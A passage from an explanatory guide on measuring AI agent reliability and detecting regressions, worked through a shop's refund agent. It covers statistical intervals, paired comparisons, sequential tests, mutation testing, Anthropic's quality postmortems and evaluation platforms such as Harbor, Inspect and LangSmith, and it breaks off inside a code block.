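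Related tasks cause the same problem. If a model generated ten versions of one complaint, the agent may fail all ten for the same reason. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors handles both cases by adding a term for scores that rise and fall together within a group. Li and colleagues use resampling instead. They draw 507 tasks at random from their own 507, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 trials of each task, and average the scores. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Even with 10,140 trials, the range for Opus 5 is more than seven points wide, from 62.8% to 70.2%.

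These methods need care with small suites and high scores. If the agent passed all 150 trials, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though a suite of 30 tasks can easily miss a rare fault. The interval is also valid only if the tasks are a random sample of some larger set of requests. The shop's balanced suite isn't a random sample, so the interval does not describe its real traffic.

### More tasks or more trials?

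The uncertainty has two parts, which Li and colleagues separate as follows:

Var(score) = (τ² + σ²/n) / T

The variance between tasks, τ², reflects how much they differ in difficulty. The variance between trials of the same task, σ², reflects luck, and n is the number of trials per task. In the shop's example, τ² is about 0.104 and σ² about 0.060. Extra trials reduce only the second part, while extra tasks reduce both:

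| Plan | Total trials | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 trial each | 30 | ± 14.5 points |
| 30 tasks, 5 trials each | 150 | ± 12.2 points |
| 30 tasks, 20 trials each | 600 | ± 11.7 points |
| 150 tasks, 1 trial each | 150 | ± 6.5 points |

If the shop wants to know how well its agent handles refunds in general, it should add new tasks rather than more repeats once it has run each existing task a few times. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, for example, reports a variance for Sonnet of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats, so differences between tasks made up more than three quarters of the total.

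More trials per task are the better choice when the question is about particular tasks. They are needed to measure pass^k and to find a rare but expensive fault, such as a double payment after a timeout. They also help when the shop only wants the agent's average on these exact 30 tasks, for example to see whether a new version does worse. Differences in difficulty between tasks then no longer add to the uncertainty, and five trials of each task give a margin of only ± 3.9 points.

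### Comparing agents task by task

Suppose a second agent scores 70% on the same 30 tasks, again with five trials each. It passes two fewer trials than the first agent on six tasks, one fewer on three, and the same number on the other 21. If the shop calculates a standard error for each agent and combines them, the difference is 10 ± 17 points, which looks like it could be chance.

But most of that uncertainty comes from the tasks, and both agents faced the same ones. The shop can remove it by subtracting the two pass rates on each task and calculating the standard error of the 30 differences:

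SE(A − B) = s(differences) / √T

Calculated this way, the same data give a difference of 10 ± 6 points, so the first agent is very probably better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, because it makes a test more sensitive without more runs. The gain depends on the same tasks being hard for both agents, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes. If their results on each task were unrelated, pairing would make little difference.

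Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty but not of luck in the trials. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs of a suite each agent needs to make a real difference show:

runs ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ_run / Δ)²

Δ is the difference to detect, and σ_run is the standard deviation of the score between runs. Usually, z₁ is 1.96, to limit false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On SWE-bench Verified, σ_run was typically 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a difference of five points takes two runs per agent, two points takes nine, and one point takes 36.

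A small suite needs more runs because random variation averages out over fewer tasks. For the shop's 30 tasks, σ_run is about 4.5 points, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 13 runs of each agent. Four runs of each would be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

Weak models may need more repeats than strong ones. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of faults in software systems. With a weaker model called Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, while a rival agent scored between 66% and 71%, so a single pass could have put either agent ahead.

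### Reliability beyond repeated success

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeating the same test won't reveal. It may fail when a customer makes typing errors, or be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures across the four. This approach draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

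**Consistency** concerns repeated runs under the same conditions. If p is an agent's pass rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

C = (2p − 1)²

The outcome measure is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. It is meant to separate reliability from ability, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. Other measures compare the types and order of actions in each run, and the time and money spent. The consistency score averages the results for outcomes, actions and resources.

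**Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the request, introduced faults in the tools, and changed the data format, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.

**Predictability** depends on whether the agent knows when it has failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence c between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score, based on a measure called the Brier score, is:

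P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

A refund agent that gets a refund wrong adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors if it was 90% sure, but only 0.09 if it was 30% sure. The study also reports calibration (whether an agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails).

**Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do:

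S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

#### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

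GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing words. Some versions changed more than the style. In one GAIA-style example, a request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located became a request for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out which city was meant.

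To test robustness to faults, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and lost connections. But according to their pseudocode, the software retried a failed call up to three times before the agent saw the fault, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a run with ten tool calls, the agent had roughly a one in five chance of seeing any fault.

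#### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, where agents search the open web and can fail in many more ways.

Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models. Nearly all the models coped well with faults and changed formats, but so few faults got through that the fault result is weak evidence of how they would handle a tool that often fails.

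Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, for most models, keeping only the most confident answers worked no better than choosing answers at random. So a shop could not rely on such an agent to pass doubtful refunds to a person. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

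#### How far the finding goes

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and GPT-4o judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these limits and that the choice of measures is partly subjective. They also note that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

The formula for outcome consistency has two further problems. With only five runs, it overstates the consistency of unreliable agents. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The score can also fall when a model improves. If a new model passes a task four times out of five that its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though any user would prefer the new model. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore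 come from models starting to solve tasks that they previously couldn't. Pass^k avoids the second problem because it never falls when the pass rate on a task rises.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. They accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can be fully confident every time.

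For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. At an average of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, so the average is a poor guide to reliability. At 99%, the range is only 92% to 99%. The objection therefore holds for benchmarks that the best agents have nearly solved, such as the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, but not for ThinkingBox, where the best average is 66.5%.

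Stronger models are often more reliable. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, replacing Luna with the stronger model Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three passes by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved in some passes and not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the benefit was in reliability. In ThinkingBox, however, GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but there are far fewer tasks that it passes in every run.

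How reliable an agent must be also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. A wrong refund takes a minute to correct if an employee approves each one before the shop pays it, but if the agent pays customers directly, the shop may not find out until somebody checks the accounts.

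## How can a team tell that a change made its agent worse?

Suppose the shop shortens its refund agent's instructions to make the replies less wordy. The old version passed 28 of the 30 scenarios and the new one passes 27. An unchanged agent's score can easily change by that much between runs, so the shop needs a rule for deciding whether the edit made the agent worse.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for this kind of testing, defines a regression as a success rate that has fallen by more than a chosen margin δ:

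p_new < p_old − δ

The margin is the largest fall the team will accept. A shop whose staff approve every refund might accept a fall of ten points, but a shop whose agent pays customers directly would want a much smaller margin. Teams can apply the same rule to cost and speed. Anthropic notes that a fixed set of tasks also gives a baseline for response time, token use and cost per task.

### What can make an agent worse

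Five things commonly change, and any of them can cause a regression:

- **The prompt.** The shorter instructions may omit the sentence that told the agent to count the 30 days from delivery.
- **The model.** A newer model may refund a customer without asking for the email address, because it infers who the customer is.
- **A tool description.** If the description of the amount field no longer mentions dollars, the agent may enter 4800 for a $48 kettle.
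- **The scaffold.** A new version may drop older messages to save tokens, including the one with the order number.
- **An outside service.** The courier may start to write dates with the month first, although nobody at the shop has changed anything.

When an agent gets worse, users tend to blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the scaffold matters by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent's scaffold, with the same model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Some of this range is noise, because the two runs gave different results on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, the scores of 35 identical releases would span roughly ten percentage points by chance alone.

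The rise in token use is clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest about 668,000. One release fixed 26% of the bugs, the same share as the previous day's release, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented tool results to the model. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software worked but not how the agent behaved.

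Changes outside the team's control are harder to identify. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had changed its systems without notice. With so few samples, the failure could also be chance. A team that compares its new version only with last month's results could mistake an outside change for an effect of its own edit. To check, it can run the old version again alongside the new one. If both do worse than the old version did last month, the cause is probably outside the agent.

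### When the fault is in the test

A change in the score can also come from the evaluation harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a company blog post based on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, describes a test of an AI data analyst in which a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting this to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

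The same defect could have made a good change look like a regression. If the team had told an agent to stop using LIMIT because customers needed complete results, its score would probably have dropped even if its analysis had improved. Repeating the trials would not have exposed the defect, because it affected every run in the same way.

The harness code that calculates the score can also contain faults. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests video models, describes a harness that included empty padding values in an average. The researchers found this only by reading the code. They recommend giving the harness a version number and treating it as part of the system under test. For the refund agent, the shop should therefore not update both the simulated customer and the agent's prompt in the same comparison.

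### Which tasks belong in the regression suite

Some regression tasks are past failures that the team has fixed, such as the toaster claim that the agent wrongly refused. Others are once-hard tasks that the agent has now mastered. Anthropic describes these tasks as "graduating" from the capability suite.

The shop needs evidence before it moves a task. Suppose the agent passes the gift-card scenario 20 times in 20 trials. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works when every trial passes, has a simple lower limit in that case:

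lower limit = n / (n + z²) = 20 / (20 + 3.84) ≈ 84%

Here n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An agent that passes 20 times in a row could therefore still fail this task about once in six attempts. If the shop assumes the agent always passes the task, it may later mistake an ordinary failure for a regression. The agent would have to pass 73 times in a row to raise the lower limit on its pass rate to 95%.

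Few teams will run 73 trials of every task at once, but they can accumulate them. Each time the shop tests an unchanged agent, it can add the results to the task's record. It should start a new record when the model or the task changes, because the older trials are then results from a different test.

### From cheap checks to real customers

Full scenarios are slow and cost money, so teams run cheaper checks first. Each layer in the table runs more of the real system than the one above it:

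| Layer | What runs | A fault it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool schema check | Code only | The description tells the model to send `order_id`, but the refund tool now expects `order_ref` | A valid call with the wrong amount |
| One decision, with the context frozen | One model call on a saved conversation | The new prompt makes the agent pay before it asks for the email address | Errors that build up over several steps, and faults in how the scaffold assembles the conversation |
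| Replay of recorded tool results | The changed parts, with saved results for the rest | Given the same order and policy, the new version refuses a valid claim | Whatever would follow a call that is not in the recording |
| Full scenario | The whole agent in a test environment | The agent pays twice after a timeout | Customers, faults and settings that the testers did not think to include |
| Production monitoring | The agent with real customers | The model provider's service gets worse overnight | Wrong refunds that nobody notices, and any fault until it has affected customers |

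The frozen decision is useful because repeating it takes far less computation than repeating a whole conversation. The shop can save the conversation up to the point where the customer has given an order number but no email address, then ask the new version for its next step 150 times. But the saved conversation came from the old version. The new one might have asked for both details in its first message, so the test may put it in a situation it would never have reached.

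### Replaying a recorded run

A team can turn an incident into a permanent test by replaying a recording of the run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every point at which a run could turn out differently: each model call, tool call and choice of the next step. In a full replay, the tool supplies all the recorded results, so the run repeats exactly, with no model calls to pay for. In a "cut-point replay", the developer chooses some steps to run live with new code, and the tool supplies the results of the other steps from the recording.

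In one of their six incidents, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. For the kettle, this would mean a refund of $4,417 on order 4417. The developer fixes the refund tool by adding a cap. The test replays the model's bad request from the recording, runs the refund tool live, and passes if the tool blocks the payment.

In all six incidents, these tests failed the unguarded code and passed both the fix and a harmless edit. A simpler method that replayed recorded results for every step failed all three versions. It never ran the tool, so it returned the original bad refund whether or not the cap existed.

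Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison, to see which ones the tests would detect. Cut-point tests detected 51, and the simpler method detected none. Of the 141 that cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The other 31 changed details that the tests didn't check, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded bad action through, but each recording tests only one input. For example, a tool that capped refunds at $4,000 would pass the test by blocking the recorded $4,417 refund, but it would still allow other excessive refunds, such as $3,000 for a kettle.

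The study used simulated models, and its tests check the code around the model, so testing a change to the model or prompt also requires running the model live. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results from a recorded investigation and comparing its observations, inferences and verdict with the old model's at each step. Like any replay, this works only while the new model makes the recorded calls. Chronicle stops the replay when a recorded step runs more or fewer times than before. This is better than inventing a result, but Chronicle does not detect when the same steps run in a different order.

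Testers also have to decide how closely two runs must match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments, and the results they returned. Comparing only tool names would miss a refund request for $84 instead of $48, but comparing every argument would flag harmless differences, such as a reworded search query.

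### How many trials reveal a fall

The shop now wants to know whether its agent's success rate has fallen from 95% to 85%. Bhardwaj gives the number of trials each version needs:

trials per version = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / δ²

For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of detecting a real fall, z₂ is 1.282. The result is 8.57 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 150 trials per version. The shop could run its 30 scenarios five times with each version. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks, so detecting a fall from 95% to 92% would take about 1,150 per version.

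Testing each scenario separately would also lead the shop to investigate many regressions that don't exist. Suppose the suite has grown to 50 scenarios and the shop applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each. If the tests are independent and the agent's performance hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the strongest result with a threshold of 5% divided by 50, the next with 5% divided by 49, and so on. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% but requires more trials. At the strictest threshold, 0.1%, detecting the same ten-point fall in a single scenario takes about 335 trials per version. Testing all 50 scenarios would take about 17,000 trials per version, more than most teams can run.

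The shop can get by with fewer runs if it tests the average over the whole suite and uses the individual scenarios to locate the problem. But an unchanged average can hide what *One Verdict Is Not Enough* calls "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The shorter instructions might fix three gift-card tasks and break three late claims. Chance also produces flips. If each of the 50 scenarios has a 95% success rate and the shop runs each version once, it should expect two or three scenarios to go from pass to fail even if the agent is no worse. The shop can rerun those scenarios with both versions and count only the new trials, because the original failures were the reason it picked them.

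### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A badly broken agent does not need 150 trials. Nor can the shop simply apply an ordinary test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, because each extra look is another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows for this. After each trial, it compares how likely the results so far would be at the lower rate and at the higher one:

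R = (0.15 / 0.05)^failures × (0.85 / 0.95)^passes

Each failure multiplies R by 3, because failures are three times as common at a success rate of 85% as at 95%. Each pass multiplies it by about 0.895. If the shop allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, it reports a regression when R reaches 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 and accepts the change when R falls to 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105. Otherwise it runs another trial.

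If the first three trials fail, R is 27, and the shop can stop and conclude that the agent has regressed. If the first 20 trials pass, R is 0.108, just above the limit for clearing the change. A 21st pass lowers R to about 0.097, which clears it. One failure along the way raises the number of passes required from 21 to 31.

The test takes roughly 40 trials on average, whether the rate is still 95% or has fallen to 85%. Some of the reduction from 150 comes from treating the old version's 95% as known, so that only the new version has to run. A fixed-size test that made the same assumption would need about 67 trials. The assumption is weak if the shop's only evidence for the 95% is a run of 20 passes.

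The shop should also draw the scenarios in random order. If the hardest three always come first, the test may stop before the agent has tried anything else.

### Deciding whether to release

A release gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release an agent. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 85%. If an agent passes 45 of 50 trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, also 90%, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. Under AgentAssay, a pass allows the release if the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

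Inconclusive results can be common when a team limits the number of trials. For routine checks, Bhardwaj suggests a limit of 30 trials per scenario, meant for drops of at least 15 points. If the shop used this limit with the ten-point test above, it would clear a sound agent only 34% of the time. The agent would have to pass all of the first 21 trials, because one failure would delay the earliest possible clearance to trial 32, past the limit.

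Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions also has a flaw. It reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as a set margin. If the margin is ten points and the true fall is exactly ten, the observed fall will be below ten about half the time. The rule would therefore miss about half of these regressions, even with 150 trials per version, rather than the 10% stated in the paper's proof. A team could fix this by requiring an observed fall of only about half the size it wants to catch.

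Letting a test pass if it succeeds at least once in three tries would stop most false alarms, but it would also hide most regressions. An agent with a success rate of 85% would pass such a test 99.7% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% would pass it 88% of the time. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of scenario tests that run on every proposed code change, reports that the results were clear when all the tests passed or all failed, but most runs fell in between. The engineer reluctantly considered the three-try rule. The engineer's other ideas, better prompts and more careful imitation tools, address the cause of the variation.

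A margin doesn't make sense for actions that must never happen. If the new version pays a customer twice in one of 150 trials, the shop should read that transcript before the release, even if the overall success rate has risen.

### Testing the test suite

Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted way to measure whether an agent's tests are adequate. The number of lines of code that the tests run is a poor measure, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on the prompt and the model.

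Mutation testing offers a partial answer. The team breaks the agent on purpose and checks whether the test suite detects the fault. Chawla and Koul did this with the code of their tools. AgentAssay extends the idea to the rest of the agent with twelve kinds of deliberate fault, such as deleting an instruction, removing a tool, putting misleading text in a tool description, substituting an older model or cutting off part of the context. The mutation score is the share of behaviour-changing faults that the suite detects.

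The shop could delete the instruction to ask for the customer's email address. If the suite still passes, the scenarios may never test that rule. Or the agent may have asked anyway because the policy document contains the same requirement, so somebody has to read the transcripts. Some of AgentAssay's other changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should make no difference to a good agent. AgentAssay also counts a change as detected if the agent's behaviour shifts measurably, even when every trial still passes, so a high score does not prove that the suite would block a bad release.

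Metamorphic testing helps when testers do not know the right answer to a task but do know how two answers should be related. AgentAssay includes relations of this kind, such as that reordering the list of tools should not change the result. The refund agent suggests others:

- Changing the customer's name should not change the refund.
- Doubling the price paid for the kettle should double the refund.
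- Moving the delivery date from 29 to 31 days ago should turn an approval into a refusal.

The shop can apply these relations to hundreds of generated orders without writing an expected outcome for each one. Because agents vary from run to run, the shop has to compare how often the old and new versions break a relation rather than react to a single violation. Two wrong answers can also satisfy a relation. For example, an agent that always refunds half the price would satisfy the first two relations.

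### Does different behaviour mean a worse agent?

AgentAssay's boldest claim is that it can detect regressions with far fewer trials by looking at more than pass or fail. It reduces each transcript to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which describe such things as the mix of tools, the number of steps, the length of the answer, errors and cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T² test:

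T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × dᵀS⁻¹d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs of each version, d is the difference between their average fingerprints, and S describes how the numbers in a fingerprint normally vary together. A large T² means the two versions behave more differently than chance would explain.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. Every model had a pass rate of 100% on every task, so there was no fall in success to detect. In the main comparison, adding fingerprints to pass-rate testing raised detection power from 0% to 86% with about 20 trials per check, but the 86% is how often the fingerprints revealed a difference in behaviour. Under the definition of a regression at the start of *AgentAssay*, all of those detections would have been false alarms. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced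 regressions are still in preparation.

The perfect pass rate also makes the sequential test look more efficient than it would be with an agent that sometimes fails. Because no trial failed, the test stopped after 22 trials every time, 78% fewer than the fixed 100. The tasks were also short. In the first set of experiments, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per trial, far fewer than the refund conversation would probably need.

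A changed fingerprint would probably have flagged the Qwen Code release that used 52% more tokens to fix the same share of bugs. But if the refund agent starts to read the policy before the order, its fingerprint may change even though its decisions stay the same or improve. And if it starts to refund $84 instead of $48, the 14 numbers may barely change. A shop could use fingerprints to choose which transcripts to read, and base the release decision on the graders' results.

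The paper reports a 100% saving, its most extreme figure, and a power of 94% for its full system, which used only stored transcripts and ran no new trials. But old transcripts cannot show what a changed agent will do. Bhardwaj concedes that detecting a regression requires new runs of the new version, and that only the old version's results can come from storage. The shop can still use stored transcripts to find tools that no scenario has exercised, or to check how often the current agent has broken a newly written rule.

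### Why Anthropic's tests missed real regressions

Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that made its Claude models perform worse for weeks before the company fixed them. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, caused by a compiler bug, sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

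Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the company's coding agent and related products. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short.

Some of these faults affected too few requests for an ordinary test to detect them. The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault ruined 0.8% of trials for an agent that otherwise passed 95%, detecting the drop would take well over 10,000 trials per version. On August 29, a routine change to traffic distribution made the error more common, affecting 16% of requests in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had consistently poor sessions while others noticed nothing. Anthropic also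 says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only the final result misses errors the agent has repaired, even though the user may have had to wait longer.

Other faults appeared only in conditions that the tests did not reproduce. The 2026 bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once when the user came back, to save money, but it kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. To test the refund agent for this kind of fault, the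 simulated customer could leave to look for the order number and return more than an hour later.

The instruction to keep answers short most resembles the shop's edit. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no regression, so Anthropic released it on April 16. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The post does not say whether the original tests lacked the right tasks or had too few trials to detect a drop that small.

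The tests did show that the medium reasoning setting slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision after about a month. More trials would not have helped, because the company had overestimated how large a decline users would accept.

In both years, the overlapping faults affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt the company had dismissed their complaints.

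After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. After the 2026 faults, it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the exact public version, and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and this didn't catch the three infrastructure faults.

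## What do evaluation platforms do, and how do they differ?

To compare two versions of the refund agent on 30 scenarios, with five attempts at each, the shop has to run 300 trials. A team can write its own harness to run them, but most of the work is the same for any agent. Evaluation platforms are ready-made software for running such trials.

### One job from start to finish

Harbor, made by the Terminal-Bench team, runs agents in containers, which are isolated packages of files and programs. LangSmith is a commercial product for testing and monitoring AI applications. LangChain's *Harbor integrations* explains how to use the two together. For the refund agent, a job would go like this:

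1. The shop names a task set and its version, as Terminal-Bench users do with `terminal-bench@4.0.0`. Harbor downloads a fixed copy of the tasks.
2. Harbor multiplies the 30 tasks by five attempts and two agents, and runs as many of the 300 trials at once as the shop allows.
3. Each trial starts in a fresh container with its own copy of the shop's database.
4. Harbor installs the agent inside the container, or connects to an agent that sends commands from outside.
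5. While the agent works, the software records the transcript, token use and cost.
6. Harbor runs the task's test script, which writes the reward to a file.
7. Harbor deletes the container and combines the results of all the trials.
8. LangSmith stores the job as an "experiment". The shop can compare it with an earlier one by reward, errors, tokens, cost and response time, and open any transcript.

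LangSmith records a crashed trial separately from a low reward, which can matter a great deal. May (2026), in *What We Learned About The Harbor Framework*, reports that 53% of 5,791 Harbor runs ended in an error, including 765 in which the agent had produced the right answer. May blames Harbor, but the post does not break the errors down by cause, and some may have come from the sandboxes or the model providers. A team that counts every crash as a failure will therefore underrate its agent, but ignoring crashes altogether would hide those that the agent caused.

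### What each platform was made for

Harbor grew out of unexpected uses of Terminal-Bench. People had started using it to build their own tests, tune prompts, train models and check agents after each code change, and the team found it hard to manage containers at that scale. Harbor can run the containers on a laptop or on any of about a dozen cloud services. It suits tasks that produce something a script can check, such as a repaired program or a row in a refunds table.

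Support for simulated conversations is newer. In Harbor's *Simulate a user*, one agent plays the user and another does the work, but so far only Claude Code and Gemini CLI can take the second role. The two agents also share a workspace, which seems to suit a programmer working with an assistant better than a customer dealing with a shop.

Inspect is an evaluation platform from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute needed agents to use a wide range of systems without putting real ones at risk. It found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet, so it built its own sandboxes. The institute's documentation, *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In one example, the agent has to find a hidden string on an isolated computer. Testers can limit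 the messages, tokens, time and money that each run uses.

LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust and Phoenix connect tests to *traces*, the records an application produces as it runs, including each model call, tool call, delay and cost. The shop could save the real conversation about the toaster as a test case, or use a model judge to grade a sample of live conversations.

These products do not necessarily provide a safe environment for the agent to act in. Langfuse publishes an example in which simulated users talk to the production version of a cooking assistant. That is harmless for recipes, but the shop would have to build a test copy of its order system before testing the refund agent this way.

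Several of these products changed hands in 2026. ClickHouse, a database company, acquired Langfuse in January and says that the core features will stay under the permissive, open-source MIT licence and that users can still host the software themselves. TechTarget reported that Cisco acquired Galileo, another evaluation company, in April. In August, Dynatrace (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed to buy Phoenix's maker, Arize, for $915 million. Braintrust raised $80 million in February at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI* (2026). A new owner can change prices or features, so a team should keep its own copies of its tasks, graders and transcripts.

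The table compares two of these products with Harbor and Inspect. It relies mainly on the projects' own documentation. The information on Inspect's licence comes from Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *Inspect*, and some details of Langfuse come from Respan, another vendor.

| | Harbor | Inspect | LangSmith | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A container for each trial, local or in the cloud | Docker, Kubernetes, Modal and others | Its own sandboxes, through Harbor | The team provides it |
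| Multi-turn simulation | Yes, with two supported agents | Testers program the dialogue | Yes, with the OpenEvals library | Yes, with the OpenEvals library |
| Repeated trials | A setting for attempts per task | A setting called "epochs" | Through Harbor | In the team's own test code |
| Graders | A test script, which can call a model | Text matching, model judges, custom code | OpenEvals graders, Harbor rewards | Model judges, custom graders |
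| Trace format | ATIF, Harbor's own | Inspect logs | LangSmith runs | OpenTelemetry or Langfuse's own tools |
| Self-hosting | Yes | Yes | On enterprise plans | Yes |
| Licence | Source code on GitHub | MIT | Commercial | MIT for the core |

Phoenix also uses OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, to collect traces.

### The same task in Harbor and in Inspect

To keep the kettle task short, suppose the customer gives all the details in one message: "The kettle from order 4417 arrived nine days ago with a cracked lid. Please refund it."

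A Harbor task is a folder. Harbor's *Overview* specifies the layout:

```text
refund-kettle/
├── instruction.md        the customer's message and the agent's job
├── task.toml             time limit, processors, memory
├── environment/
│   └── Dockerfile        builds the test shop and its three tools
├── solution/
│   └── solve.sh          the reference solution
└── tests/
    └── test.sh           the grader
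```

The grader, `test.sh`, could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
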